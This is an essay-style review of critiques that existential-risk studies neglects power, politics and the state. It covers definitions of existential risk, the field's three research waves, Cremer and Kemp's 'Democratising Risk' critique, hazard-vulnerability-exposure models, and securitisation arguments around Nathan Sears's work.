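# The charge that existential-risk studies neglects power, politics and the state

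## The field and the five claims made against it

Existential-risk studies is the study of how humanity might die out, collapse beyond recovery or end in a permanent dystopia, and how to prevent these outcomes. Its researchers study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change and asteroid impacts. Political scientists, security scholars and some of the field's own members accuse it of neglecting power, politics and the state. They argue, roughly, that its researchers examine dangerous technologies closely but overlook the people and governments who build them.

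### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) qualified both parts. Extinction now had to be "premature", meaning before technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. The potential lost had to be potential "for desirable future development". Another Oxford philosopher, Ord (2020), shortened the definition in *The precipice* to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorted the outcomes by what gets locked in, which could be a world without humans, a world without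 civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

These definitions cover much more than extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024), two critics from inside the field, point out in *Democratising Risk* that a society that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe. Nobody in it has died early, but Bostrom's idea of potential includes spreading through space and developing into something more than human, and a billion static years rule that out. His 2002 scheme classes such cases as "crunches", in which human life goes on but never reaches a posthuman stage, and lists a "static social equilibrium" as a possible cause. In his 2013 scheme, the same society falls under permanent stagnation. Under Ord's short definition, whether this society counts depends on what one takes "potential" to include.

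Cremer and Kemp add that the definition makes this calm billion years morally equivalent to near-term extinction in a nuclear war. That is partly fair, since Bostrom does call stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction. But he also writes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, so a reader could accept his classification and still prefer the static society. Even so, using technological maturity as the standard is a choice, and much of the political dispute starts with it.

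Global catastrophic risk is a looser term that covers worldwide disasters from which humanity may recover. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) collects several definitions: one requires the death of about a tenth of the world's population or comparable damage, while another requires only serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would meet either definition, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. Permanence also determines whether tyranny counts as existential. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as horrible but endurable, and a stable, repressive world government as an existential risk.

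### From the bomb to three waves of research

Scientists worried about human extinction long before the field had a name, and their worry was openly political. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Ten years later, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear arms. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from firestorms blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Beard and Torres note that many of these scientists called for a world government, or at least much more public control over the uses of science. Einstein wanted only a supranational body to hold nuclear weapons. According to *The precipice*, philosophers of the time discussed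 these issues as "nuclear ethics", and the discussion faded when the Cold War ended.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide what followed into three waves. They warn that the waves overlap and that many scholars have moved between them. (Theirs is not quite a neutral history, since they count some of Torres's own work in the third wave.)

The first wave rested on two moral views. Total utilitarianism holds that more happy lives make a better world, no matter who lives them or when. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. On these views, the future is enormously valuable. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years, there would be at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would therefore save at least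 a hundred million lives in expectation. He concluded that someone acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

The first wave of existential-risk research sorted disasters by their main cause, traced the chain from cause to catastrophe and looked for a link to break. This method suits asteroids, but for nuclear war the chain runs from conflict to firestorms to soot to famine, which leaves out the causes of the conflict.

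Effective altruism brought the second wave after 2009, along with money and recruits. The movement uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Its members began with global poverty. Some then reasoned that most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, and arrived at longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the overriding priority in many decisions. Effective altruists rank causes by importance, tractability and neglect. Nuclear security and climate change already had large communities working on them, so the last two criteria led many longtermists to focus on controlling advanced AI. Engineered pandemics also became a higher priority. Beard and Torres, whose history ends in 2020, thought that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large portion of the field,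 "maybe a significant majority".

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy shaped the third wave. They study societies' exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard itself. In a supervolcanic eruption, the volcano is the hazard, the loss of sunlight is the exposure and the failure of agriculture is the vulnerability. A small shock may bring down a fragile society, so an existential catastrophe need not begin with an existential hazard. Karin Kuhlemann, one of these researchers, complained that her colleagues preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow, messy ones such as soil erosion. The third wave therefore already partly answers the charge of neglect, though it studies fragile systems without necessarily asking who runs them.

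Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018. Both Oxford institutes have since closed, the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024 and the Global Priorities Institute at the end of July 2025. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen hiring and fundraising at Bostrom's institute from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Daily Nous reported in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty had not made public its reasons for the freeze. The Oxford Times quoted a university spokesperson who mentioned only a review of research structures.

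The Future of Humanity Institute claimed in its closing statement that leading AI laboratories, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised centres now pursue its old topics. Institutes tend to be generous when they describe their own legacy. But if the claim is right, the charge matters more than it used to, because the field's ideas have moved from a philosophy department into organisations that build or govern AI.

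### Five claims in one charge

Critics usually bring the charge as a bundle. Cremer and Kemp, whose target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach" of the first wave and its heirs, object in a single chapter to unrepresentative values, elite influence, simplistic models of threats and advice that could backfire. Evidence for one complaint then lends colour to the rest. Taken apart, the charge contains five claims:

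1. Researchers in the field do not explain who produces the risks they study.
2. They prefer technical remedies and remedies run by elites.
3. A narrow group decides for everyone.
4. The field has no theory of how states behave.
5. The field's own advice can strengthen dangerous powers. (Cremer and Kemp's term for the wider problem is "response risk", the harm that an attempt to prevent disaster may itself cause.)

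Any one of these claims could be true while the other four are false. A research centre that works on nuclear war, for example, could have any one of the faults without the others.

Suppose the staff of a research centre take the world's nuclear arsenals as given and study only what governments do with them in a crisis. They have a theory of states, namely deterrence theory, but they don't study the ministries, weapons laboratories and contractors that produced the warheads. Suppose also that citizens from many countries weigh the centre's proposals, and that it recommends arms cuts that legislatures would debate and vote on. Of the five claims, only the one about who produces risk holds against this centre.

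In another version of the case, the staff have an excellent account of the arms makers and of government behaviour, and the same citizens choose the remedies. After hearing every option, the citizens choose coded locks on the warheads and quiet talks between the two sides' officers. These remedies are technical and run by elites, but no narrow group imposed them, and the locks don't give anyone a new weapon.

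A dozen physicists might instead decide among themselves how much nuclear danger the world should accept, and then devote themselves to a mass campaign for disarmament. Even if they were right about arms makers and governments, and their campaign weakened every arsenal on Earth, a few people would still have chosen for everyone. The signatories of the 1955 manifesto were a small, unelected group with a political remedy, so they were closer to these physicists than to the technocrats the critics describe.

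The staff of a centre with no theory of states might name the arms makers, answer to a broad public and want parliaments to vote on a disarmament treaty, but still assume that governments will sign and keep any treaty that makes them all safer. They would not ask why a government might cheat for fear that its rival will, or why officials might defy their own voters. The treaty would probably have no effect, which would be a waste but would make nobody more dangerous.

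Einstein's proposal covers the remaining case. A representative and politically literate centre could recommend, with the voters' approval, that one world body answerable to an elected assembly hold all the warheads. Even if the centre's staff foresaw that the body might abuse its power and judged this a smaller danger than war, they would still have helped to create the most heavily armed authority in history.

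Logically separate claims may still be causally linked. Perhaps a narrow group overlooks the producers of risk because it is narrow, or because some of those producers fund it. Either explanation would need its own evidence.

### What would count as evidence

Reading the literature can largely settle whether researchers explain who produces risk. The critics are right if the field's most influential works describe hazards in detail but leave out the firms, ministries and armies behind them, and wrong if researchers regularly identify those actors and change their recommendations accordingly. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argues that two rivals with nanotechnology would each have reason to build up weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. This is a small piece of theory about how states behave, so it counts against the blanket claim that the field has no such theory. But Bostrom says almost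 nothing there about who inside a state wants the weapons or profits from them, so the paper does little to rebut the claim that the field fails to explain who produces risk.

One arms-race argument is also a weak theory of the state. A better test is whether the field's policy proposals include an account of when a government would comply, cheat or use the new powers for its own ends. If the proposals simply rely on a well-meaning government, that supports the critics. Models that could have distinguished lasting arms agreements from failed ones would be strong evidence against the critics.

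If the field prefers technical and elite-run remedies, that preference should show up in grants, staff time and recommendations. Statements of interest in political reform are weaker evidence. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, listed better political systems among the ways to improve the long-run future, and the Global Priorities Institute issued a paper on longtermist institutional reform, but neither fact shows how much effort went into political remedies. To establish that the preference is a mistake, critics must also show that researchers passed over political remedies that were at least as promising. Defenders can reply with evidence that technical remedies remove more risk for the same money.

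To test the claim that a narrow group decides, researchers can survey the field's members and the public to measure how narrow the group is. It is harder to show that the group decides. Cremer and Kemp note that the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk in a report and that Boris Johnson referred to Ord while he was British prime minister. These examples show that the field has access to policymakers, but evidence of deciding would have to include policies that changed because of the field and against the wishes of the people affected. The claim would be weakened if large and varied groups deliberated and then chose the field's priorities for themselves. Bostrom thinks it plausible that most of the world's population would come to favour reducing existential risk after such deliberation. Researchers can test that, though finding a majority against extinction would not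 show that a majority favours technological maturity.

The claim that the field's advice strengthens dangerous powers is the hardest of the five to prove. A critic has to show that a weapon, an agency or a surveillance power resulted from the field's recommendations and would not have come about without them. Cases in which a warning led to restraint would count against the claim, but they are just as hard to prove. According to Beard and Torres, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. But a statesman's compliment is weak evidence of causation, and Sagan gave his warning some twenty years before the field existed.

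## The reformers' case from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released *Democratising Risk* as a preprint in 2021, while Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought the academic study of extinction was overdue and wanted to reform it. An anthology reissued the paper in 2024.

The reformers argue that the standard definitions of existential risk contain moral values that only a small minority of people hold. They say these values, together with an assumption about where dangers come from, influence which risks researchers rank first, and that the field may therefore recommend remedies that do more harm than good. These claims are less closely linked than they look, since researchers with a perfectly neutral definition could still give dangerous advice.

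### The techno-utopian approach

The techno-utopian approach, as Cremer and Kemp call it, combines the first wave's transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism. Its followers believe that failing to reach a technologically mature, posthuman future would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today therefore have an overwhelming duty to bring it about, by exceptional actions if necessary.

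Cremer and Kemp describe this approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that keeps the essential features of something that varies in practice. They point out that people speak of capitalism in general although capitalist countries differ. They grant that many publications endorse only some of the beliefs, but argue that the most widely read ones share the vision. As evidence, they report that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a rival framework from 2018 had 24. The older papers had many more years to collect citations, but the gap is too wide for age alone to explain.

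Showing that one author rejects transhumanism doesn't refute an ideal type that includes it, because nobody claimed that every author accepts it. For the same reason, the ideal type can't establish that a criticism applies to any particular author. Cremer and Kemp partly concede this in a footnote, where they limit their criticisms of a publication to the elements it relies on. That rule is fair, and it is easy to apply to Bostrom's 2013 paper, which puts technological maturity at the centre of its scheme, but much harder to apply to Ord's book.

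Haydn Belfield, another researcher in the field, had defended Ord's version some months before the preprint came out, in reply to a short polemical book by Torres. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Belfield granted that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that newer formulations, above all Ord's, do not face the same challenges. Cremer and Kemp's case therefore depends a good deal on what they can show about Ord.

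### Values in the definition

Ord's short definition doesn't specify what humanity's long-term potential is for. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level before holding a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion about which future to choose. People can support this plan without wanting posthuman descendants.

Cremer and Kemp reply that Ord's own preferences still shape his definition. He dwells on transhumanist expansion into space in his last chapter, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why a good future needs farms or cities. A reader who cares most about equality or virtue might not consider that a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp add that Bostrom at least states his values openly, so others can reject them. Ord's definition also has no thresholds, so two researchers could disagree about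 how much potential must be lost, or how permanently, with neither able to prove the other wrong.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the order of Ord's plan. They ask how humanity can know which dangers threaten its potential, or when it has become safe, if it has not yet decided what that potential is. The best answer is that people can protect their options before they choose among them. Cremer and Kemp accept a version of this answer for asteroid strikes, which would destroy almost every future that anyone might plausibly want, and they expect most people to agree that extinction should be avoided.

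The answer is much less convincing for dystopia. A civilisation locked for ever into either a cruel tyranny or a decent democracy has lost most of its options. An author who calls only the tyranny a catastrophe needs a view about what makes a society good. The claim that definitions carry values therefore still matters for dystopia, stagnation and many kinds of collapse. It is also true of extinction, but almost harmless there because the values involved are so widely shared.

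Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four parts. Philosophers would study whether and why extinction is bad, and also which forms of society are worth having. Scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and what could cause extinction, and they could start before the philosophers had finished. The division can't be complete, because anyone who asks whether a safety measure is proportionate is back in ethics. But others have found something like it workable. In a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, adopted a working definition that covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, with no reference to potential. (Cremer and Kemp's question about agriculture could be put to this definition too, since it still ranks a lasting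 collapse alongside extinction.)

### Whose values?

To show that few people hold techno-utopian values, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a subset of that group, and techno-utopian values include total utilitarianism, so philosophers who hold the full set must be a minority. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

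This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Neither survey sampled the public or the field, and answers from members of a transhumanist association can't show what everyone else thinks of transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept its premises if asked. Their guess that the package is rare worldwide is probably right.

Defenders can answer that the package is optional, because nearly every moral view condemns human extinction. Cremer and Kemp agree, and cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Someone who agrees with her has strong reason to support pandemic preparedness.

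The answer justifies preventing extinction, but not strong longtermism. On Finneron-Burns's view, the stakes are limited by the harm to people who would live through the disaster. Total utilitarians also count all the lives that would have followed, which more or less removes that limit. Both want to avoid extinction, but they could disagree greatly about what the living should give up to make it slightly less likely.

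Some philosophers in the field handle such disagreements by weighting each moral theory by how likely they think it is to be true. Cremer and Kemp object that very large future populations tend to overwhelm everything else in the sum. Suppose someone is 99% confident that only the eight billion people now alive count, and gives 1% to total utilitarianism, with 10^16 future lives at stake. The weighted stakes are about 8 × 10^9 lives under the first theory and 10^14 under total utilitarianism, which is more than ten thousand times as many. A method intended to respect moral disagreement can therefore give the decision to a small minority. The calculation assumes that lives can be compared across theories, which philosophers also dispute.

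None of this proves the minority wrong, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say that how many people hold a view has no bearing on whether it is true. They object to relying on a single unusual view while nobody knows which view is right, and this objection holds despite the gaps in their surveys.

### From values to rankings

Cremer and Kemp argue that these values distort priorities through expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In a more extreme version of his calculation about a billion years on Earth, Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future with 10^54 people. Lowering the risk of losing that future by one part in 10^20 would then gain 10^32 lives in expectation. By this arithmetic, a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing beats one that saves everyone now alive. Philosophers call being willing to follow such calculations "fanaticism". The field's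 usual defence is that its main worries, such as advanced AI, are far more probable than that. Cremer and Kemp answer that this only sidesteps the problem, because it leaves the rule unchanged.

They are right about the rule, but the defence weakens their claim that values steer the rankings. Ord puts AI at the top of his list because he thinks it the likeliest cause of existential catastrophe, at about one in ten over the next century. A person who cares only about people alive today, and who accepts that estimate and expects such a catastrophe to kill them, would also put AI near the top. So for the dangers that might kill everyone, most of the ranking comes from probability estimates. (These are open to attack on other grounds. Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that researchers favoured AI over climate change because nobody could yet rule out a speculative story about it, whereas evidence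 constrained the stories about climate.)

Moral values matter more in separating existential catastrophes from all the others. Bostrom warned against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Cremer and Kemp think these would plausibly include work on disasters that humanity would survive. Ord is more moderate and would spend some resources on such disasters as "risk factors" that make an existential catastrophe more likely. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands society and the Earth well enough to tell which catastrophes would be existential, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead.

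The other influence on the rankings is what Cremer and Kemp call the exogenous threat model. In this model, technological progress produces hazards more or less by itself, and researchers ask only what each hazard will do when it arrives. The model leaves out the people who fund, order and build the technology, along with the option of stopping them. The remaining option is "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. For AI, according to Cremer and Kemp, Ord recommended research into making general AI safe, but not moratoria, citizen surveys or transparency measures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, then echoed his recommendations in a report for policymakers.

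The model fits some authors much better than others. Cremer and Kemp mention writers who explain dangerous technology by military and economic competition between states, and say the result is the same because these writers also tend to rule out stopping it. But competition between states is a social cause, so a researcher who believes in it at least knows where to intervene, for instance with an arms treaty, whereas one who thinks technology advances by itself can only prepare. Cremer and Kemp therefore have a better case about the field's recommendations than about its theories. They show that influential authors give restraint little attention (whether restraint could work is a separate dispute), but not that the whole field thinks technology advances by itself.

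### What a list of hazards leaves out

Cremer and Kemp borrow a richer model of risk from climate science and disaster research. Third-wave researchers study hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The borrowed model adds response, meaning what people do about the danger, which may itself cause harm. One of their examples is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

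Spraying particles to cool the climate doesn't look like a threat to civilisation, so it doesn't appear on a list of catastrophic hazards. Suppose governments spray for decades while greenhouse gases keep accumulating. Farmers plant for the cooler climate, and the particles mask more and more warming. Then a nuclear war destroys the spraying system, and nobody can rebuild it for years. The masked warming then arrives quickly, an effect known as "termination shock", and threatens harvests that the war has already damaged.

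In this case, the war is the hazard and the need for constant spraying is the vulnerability. Exposure is the reach of the warming that the spraying had hidden, including how many people live off the crops it would hit. The spraying began as a response to climate change, and it created the dependence that makes the interruption so dangerous. An analyst who listed nuclear war and climate change separately could estimate both competently without noticing that each decade of spraying makes the war deadlier. With the model, the analyst could also find remedies that the list doesn't reveal, such as limiting how much warming the particles hide or building a second spraying system far from any likely target.

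Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, had introduced much of this thinking to the field. They wrote existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The factors have no units, so the formula is more like a checklist than a calculation, but the multiplication captures the third wave's point about small shocks and fragile societies. An apocalypse can therefore be "boring", a slow decline that starts with a shock nobody would have listed as a threat.

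Liu and colleagues also sorted vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, like the lack of an asteroid defence, or from negligence, under which they place aerosol spraying. Governments maintain others on purpose. Under the American nuclear posture, one central authority can order a launch based on warnings from systems that sometimes fail, and the state accepts the danger of an accident because being able to launch quickly strengthens deterrence. Sorting vulnerabilities by origin has a political use that a list of hazards lacks, because it raises the question of who decided to leave people vulnerable.

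Liu and colleagues worried that technical fixes might produce only "symbolic" safety. Politicians could fund vaccine production or AI safety research, declare the problem solved and leave society as fragile as before. But they did not think the field was studying the wrong things. They accepted that for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and the only defence is to stop the hazard. Defenders of technical work can build on this concession. If a hostile superintelligence could defeat any society, however well run, the hazard is the right place to start. Whether hazard-first thinking is a mistake therefore depends partly on what one thinks the hazard is like, and a better formula for risk can't settle that question.

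The taxonomy is not very tidy either. It lists misaligned AI as a vulnerability but AI in general as an exposure. Cremer and Kemp want risk assessments that other researchers can replicate, but two researchers using this taxonomy could easily classify the same danger differently.

Still, the approach has spread since 2021. Sundaram and Mani call it influential, and they describe a study (of which Mani was lead author) that looked for "pinch points", places where shipping lanes and undersea cables cluster near volcanoes, so that a moderate eruption might cause global damage. A 2023 report for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, described in the blog post *What could go wrong?*, also looked for hazards that could set off a global cascade when combined with particular vulnerabilities and exposures. The charge that the field as a whole looks only at hazards was fairer when Cremer and Kemp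 made it than it is now. International governance has changed less, and according to Sundaram and Mani it still tends to deal with hazards one at a time.

The debate about volcanoes also shows how easily supporters of the two approaches misunderstand each other. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for volcanic risk this century with an estimate by Cassidy and Mani as high as 1 in 6, and they report the argument that estimates like Ord's can leave the subject short of funding. But Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, while Cassidy and Mani estimated the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. Both numbers could be right if civilisation nearly always recovers. The disagreement is about what happens after the eruption, when vulnerability and response matter most.

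### When the remedy does the harm

The last step of Cremer and Kemp's argument is that the field's advice could itself cause catastrophe. They worry that space settlement could start an arms race, that human enhancement could create a biological caste system, and that fear of extinction could serve to justify emergency powers and mass surveillance. Above all, they think the techno-utopian approach traps its followers, who believe that new technologies carry most of the risk but also regard permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. The followers' own definition of catastrophe therefore rules out the obvious solution, which is to stop building dangerous technologies.

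The trap applies to anyone who accepts Bostrom's 2013 scheme in full. It applies less to those who would only delay a technology, since a century's pause is not permanent stagnation. It barely applies to researchers who study extinction because it would kill people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp call the response risk of the techno-utopian approach "especially high". That implies a comparison with the alternatives, which they say they will not make. Every alternative has response risks too. A moratorium might push research into secret military laboratories, and a citizens' assembly might choose badly or too late. They also recall that Stalin twisted Marx's ideas to justify a dictatorship Marx never intended. The analogy shows that people can abuse a doctrine with high stakes, but it applies to climate activism and most religions as much as to longtermism.

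Almost nobody in the field now publicly disputes the more modest claim that researchers should consider the possible harm of their own advice before they give it. In a March 2024 statement, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk recalled academics who wrongly predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people, and others who warned that humanity would degenerate. The resulting campaigns greatly harmed people judged unfit to make their own reproductive choices. Kemp signed the statement, as did Ord and Belfield.

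### Pluralism

Cremer and Kemp asked for better risk models, a wider range of people in the field, and deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine its policy proposals. The request for a wider range of people led to a small movement for pluralism. In May 2023, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a joint workshop, and in August some of the participants released the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, written mainly by Gideon Futerman. Its 18 signatories included staff from both institutes, such as Anders Sandberg from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Matthijs Maas, a co-author of the paper on boring apocalypses, also signed.

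The reformers argued that the evidence about existential risk is too sparse to favour a single method, so the field should use several. They wanted more political science, sociology, anthropology and peace studies. They also wanted the power to fund research to be shared across the community rather than held by a few funders. They acknowledged that a more pluralist field would quarrel more and agree on priorities more slowly, and that its most influential members would have to give up some power.

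One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum dismissed the statement as an appeal for applause and asked for a list of what the field lacks and what it should continue to lack. Another wrote that if differences are a strength, the authors should also welcome Trump supporters and homophobes, and suspected that they really wanted more left-wing environmentalists. The demand for a list is a little unfair, because the authors had named the disciplines they wanted. The other complaint is harder to dismiss, because a community that welcomes disagreement still has to decide which disagreements to tolerate, and the statement has no rule for that. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) did include political ideology among the valuable kinds of pluralism in its own statement, though it concentrated on ethical views.

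The field remains geographically narrow. Sundaram and Mani searched English-language publications up to 2024 and found that authors in the United States and Britain produced 64.8% of the work, while authors in Africa produced 1.1%. A search in English will miss some research from elsewhere, but they also knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to these risks.

Both critics and those they had criticised signed the 2024 Cambridge statement, which set out the principle that "everyone must have a say in how society responds" to global threats. The signatories included Jaan Tallinn, the technology millionaire who co-founded the Cambridge centre. The statement does not include the earlier demand to stop a few funders from controlling decisions about research support.

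## The case from security studies and political theory

Cremer and Kemp worried that people could use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the Copenhagen School developed the theory in the 1990s, mostly with states in mind. Several critics have since asked what happens when the aim is to save the human species.

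### How an issue becomes a matter of security

According to the theory, calling something a security problem is itself an action, a bit like making a promise. A speaker, usually someone with authority, announces that a danger threatens the existence of something people value, such as a nation. The speaker then asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, arguing that ordinary politics would be too slow or too weak. The attempt to securitise the danger succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the government can then keep secrets, suspend rights or spend huge sums with much less argument than usual. The danger may be real or imaginary.

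In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch made this kind of appeal on behalf of humankind. He told the other delegates at the United Nations that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a speech Lewis-Jones (2025) quotes at the head of *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. Baruch was addressing their governments, and the threat he wanted to protect humankind from was atomic war. He proposed an exceptional measure, an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and punish cheats, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place, so Soviet diplomats could easily suspect that the appeal to humanity served American interests.

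### Humankind as the thing to protect

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, thought security policy should start with protecting humankind. *Existential Security* (Sears 2020) deals with threats that people create and that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation. Governments already had the ideas of national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individual people. Sears found both badly suited to such threats and warned that governments might make the threats worse by treating them as matters of national security.

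A government that builds more warheads to protect its citizens may deter an attack. But if deterrence fails, the larger arsenals burn more cities, and the soot causes a nuclear winter that ruins harvests everywhere, including at home. Even a powerful state can't escape this. Sears called this condition "survival interdependence", a term that appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum that reprints the abstracts of his papers. If every nation's survival depends on humanity's, a government that cares only about its own people still has reason to protect everyone.

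This argument relies on very few of the values that Cremer and Kemp attacked, because the danger to people alive today is enough to justify it. In another paper, Sears examined eight leading states and asked which could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. He named China, Russia and the United States, and concluded that they bore a different degree of responsibility from the rest.

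### Who is "humanity", and who decides?

The journal *Global Policy* marked Sears's death with five responses to his work. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, introduced them and noted that his 2020 article was still the most cited in the journal's series for early-career researchers. The sharpest criticism came from Tom Hobson, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credited Sears with the first explicit account of security in the field, but thought his colleagues had mostly treated risks as plain facts and security as plainly good.

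Critics objected first to the word "humanity". Europeans have at times called other peoples savages, classing them with nature and excluding them from humanity. Speaking of one vulnerable species can also obscure who produces a danger and who suffers from it. A farmer on a flooding delta and the owner of an oil company both belong to humanity, but they haven't contributed equally to climate change and won't suffer equally from it. Sears can partly answer this, since protecting everyone doesn't require blaming everyone, and he assigns blame quite precisely in his paper on the great powers. But he also conceded part of the point. Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023), quotes a message in which Sears called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference" and wrote that different communities might put different threats first.

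Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats, which will do harm by a direct and visible route, from risks, which only make some future harm possible. A missile in flight is a threat, while a laboratory that could make a dangerous virus is a risk. An emergency over a missile ends once the missile is gone, but an emergency over what somebody might do in a laboratory has no obvious end and makes every competent biologist a potential suspect. Hobson and Corry regard the worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019 as the most dramatic sign of where this could lead.

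Treating something as a risk need not lead to emergency measures, because governments handle many risks without them. Inspectors check aircraft and reactors year after year under ordinary law, and airline passengers keep their rights. The danger comes from applying emergency methods to risks, and researchers can study possible harms or propose rules for laboratories without asking for such methods.

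Sears believed he could move the idea of security from the nation to the species because its logic was "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". Hobson and Corry doubt this. Wæver based his model on how states came to talk about security after the Second World War, and he used it to warn scholars who wanted to extend that language to poverty or the environment. In his view, they would also import its division of the world into "us" and "them". A planetary version might bring secrecy, military planning and the assumption that some world authority can declare an emergency.

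Thomas Diez, in *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* (2023), calls securitisation "regressive" when people treat an "Other" as the threat to their existence. Looking for an enemy is especially awkward when the group under threat is all of humanity, which seems to have no Other outside itself, short of an alien invasion. Sears was concerned with threats that people create, so anyone who protects humanity from them has to restrain some of its members, and whoever chooses those members has a great deal of power.

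Hobson and Corry's last objection concerns this choice. They draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal law no longer applies. In an emergency for the whole species, someone must decide what counts as humanity's survival and what people may do to secure it. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Sears himself wrote that no world body has the authority to speak or act for humankind on security. In his theory of why states fail to protect humankind, this leaves the matter to the great powers.

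Lewis-Jones defends Sears's framework and applies it to nuclear weapons, but he inadvertently strengthens this objection. He argues that the framework will succeed only if states present it as part of their own national security. That is realistic, but it would leave humanity's safety to the ministries whose habits worry Hobson and Corry.

Steven Bernstein's response in the same journal section, *Existential security and the governance challenge* (2023), is subtitled "Confronting the antinomies of securitisation". An antinomy is a clash between two principles that both seem sound. In his tribute, Belfield describes one in which governments may need a sense of emergency before they cooperate against a danger as large as nuclear war, but it can also be an excuse for illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

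Governments have so far had more trouble with the first half of this problem. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) judge in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that every attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change for all humanity has failed. The danger Hobson and Corry describe may be real, but they have little direct evidence of how likely it is.

### Foucault and the power to kill everyone

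Scholars who distrust talk of "humanity" often draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who spent much of his career attacking people who claimed to speak for everyone. In *The Power to Kill Life Itself*, Zimmer (2025) argues that Foucault treated human extinction differently.

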